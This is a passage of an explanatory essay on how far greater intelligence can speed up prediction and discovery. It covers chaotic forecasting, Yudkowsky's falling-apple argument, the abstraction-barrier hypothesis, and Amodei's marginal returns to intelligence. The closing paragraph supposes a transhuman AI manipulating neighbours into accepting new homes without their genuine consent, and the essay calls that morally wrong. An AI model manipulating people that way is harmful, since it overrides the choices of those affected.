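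### Forecasts that run out

As with the weather, small errors in any *chaotic* system keep multiplying, so pushing a forecast further takes many times more precision.

The planets are another example. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the sun, in 100 million years. The error grows tenfold every ten million years. A mind that knew the Earth's position to within the width of an atom, which is a hundred billion times more precise, could therefore predict its position only about 110 million years further ahead.

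Dario Amodei of Anthropic draws the same conclusion in *Machines of Loving Grace*, using the motion of three bodies under gravity as his example. He expects even incredibly powerful AI to predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now.

This applies to exact forecasts, which people often don't need. Climate scientists can estimate average temperatures decades ahead without knowing the weather on any particular day. People may also be able to steer a system that they can't predict for long, and chaos can make steering easier because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s, NASA engineers used this sensitivity to send a spacecraft with little fuel past the moon several times and on to a comet.

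### What a falling apple can teach

A mind might also lack the data it needs. Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. In the story, humanity receives a message from the stars at one bit a second. After 16,384 bits the message starts to nearly repeat itself, so people realise it is made up of rows, like a picture. Yudkowsky thinks a huge team of cryptographers and physicists could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. He adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

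In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist calls this claim wrong, or at least misleading, with good reason. Three frames are enough to calculate the apple's acceleration, but not to check whether it is constant. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by around one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a one-metre fall. If each pixel covered a millimetre, the camera would have to be about a million times sharper to detect the difference.

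Yudkowsky claimed only that the mind would consider general relativity, perhaps without favouring it. That claim is easier to defend, because a mind that worked through simple equations systematically might list the theory before seeing any apple. It would also list an enormous number of wrong theories, and reasoning alone can't eliminate those that fit the data equally well. No yes-or-no experiment is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of a list of equally likely theories, so choosing one from a million takes about 20 experiments, however clever the physicist.

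Better thinking can achieve a lot when the data already exist. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and Einstein explained the discrepancy 56 years later. A smarter physicist might have done it earlier. But particle physics now has many ingenious theories and too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

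### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a further limit that would apply to today's kind of AI. Developers train it mainly on things humans have produced, so it starts with human concepts. Under the *abstraction barrier* hypothesis, such an AI can recombine those concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones from raw observations. Lerchner argues that computation could never do this without an agent that experiences the world.

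Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but no human could have done it either. Getting from Newton's *Principia* to general relativity took many scientists 228 years and a great many experiments. A fairer test would be to give the model the observations Newton had and see whether it could get as far as he did.

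AlphaZero is some evidence against a strict version of the hypothesis, since it never saw a human game but developed chess ideas that surprised grandmasters. But its designers gave it the board and the rules, so it never had to find concepts in raw observations. AI's mathematical results also start from concepts people had already defined, though they suggest that a mind confined to human concepts could still go well beyond what humans have done with them.

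The barrier might therefore matter more for science than for mathematics. If new concepts have to be tested against the physical world, AI may form them no faster than it can run experiments. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of AIs might still become superintelligent even if the barrier kept each member near human level.

### Thinking, experiments, time and consent

Most of the physical limits are so far above human performance that they won't matter for a long time. But many problems are already held up by something other than a lack of intelligence.

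In October 2024, Amodei proposed borrowing from economics to ask about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. By analogy, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He listed five things that could limit a very intelligent mind: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics.

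His main example was biology, where he guessed that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thought that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field, and that the same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some could also have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

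Amodei was very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a treatment needs eight rounds of experiments, each lasting six months and designed from the results of the last. Those rounds take four years, however smart the researchers are. An AI could run a hundred such projects at once, but it could finish each one sooner only by using fewer or shorter rounds.

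Since then, mathematics has provided the clearest evidence about a field limited mainly by thinking. A proof requires neither a laboratory nor anyone's permission. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recounts being asked at a dinner in November 2026 whether AI would still need several more years to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He heard the news of the proof the next morning.

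Biology has had no comparable test. Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years starts only once AI meets his definition of powerful AI, which present systems only partly meet. AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence for his forecast, because we can infer little from it about how many rounds of experiments a smarter biologist would need.

The table gives rough judgements about what mainly holds up several valuable problems.

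| Problem | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Thinking |
| Finding security flaws in software | Thinking |
| Choosing between theories in particle physics | Experiments |
| Showing that a drug slows human ageing | Time |
| Building homes where the neighbours object | Consent |

A more intelligent mind can sometimes find a way around an obstacle it can't remove. Researchers testing a drug against ageing can't make participants age faster, but if they found a reliable biological sign of ageing, they could measure the drug's effect years before the participants grew old. Amodei expects a very intelligent mind to get around more and more of these obstacles, though not the laws of physics.

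Consent is a different kind of obstacle, because some ways around it are morally wrong. AI is already more persuasive than professional canvassers, and a transhuman mind might be able to talk people into almost anything. If it manipulated the neighbours into accepting the new homes, the builders could start work, but without the neighbours' genuine consent.
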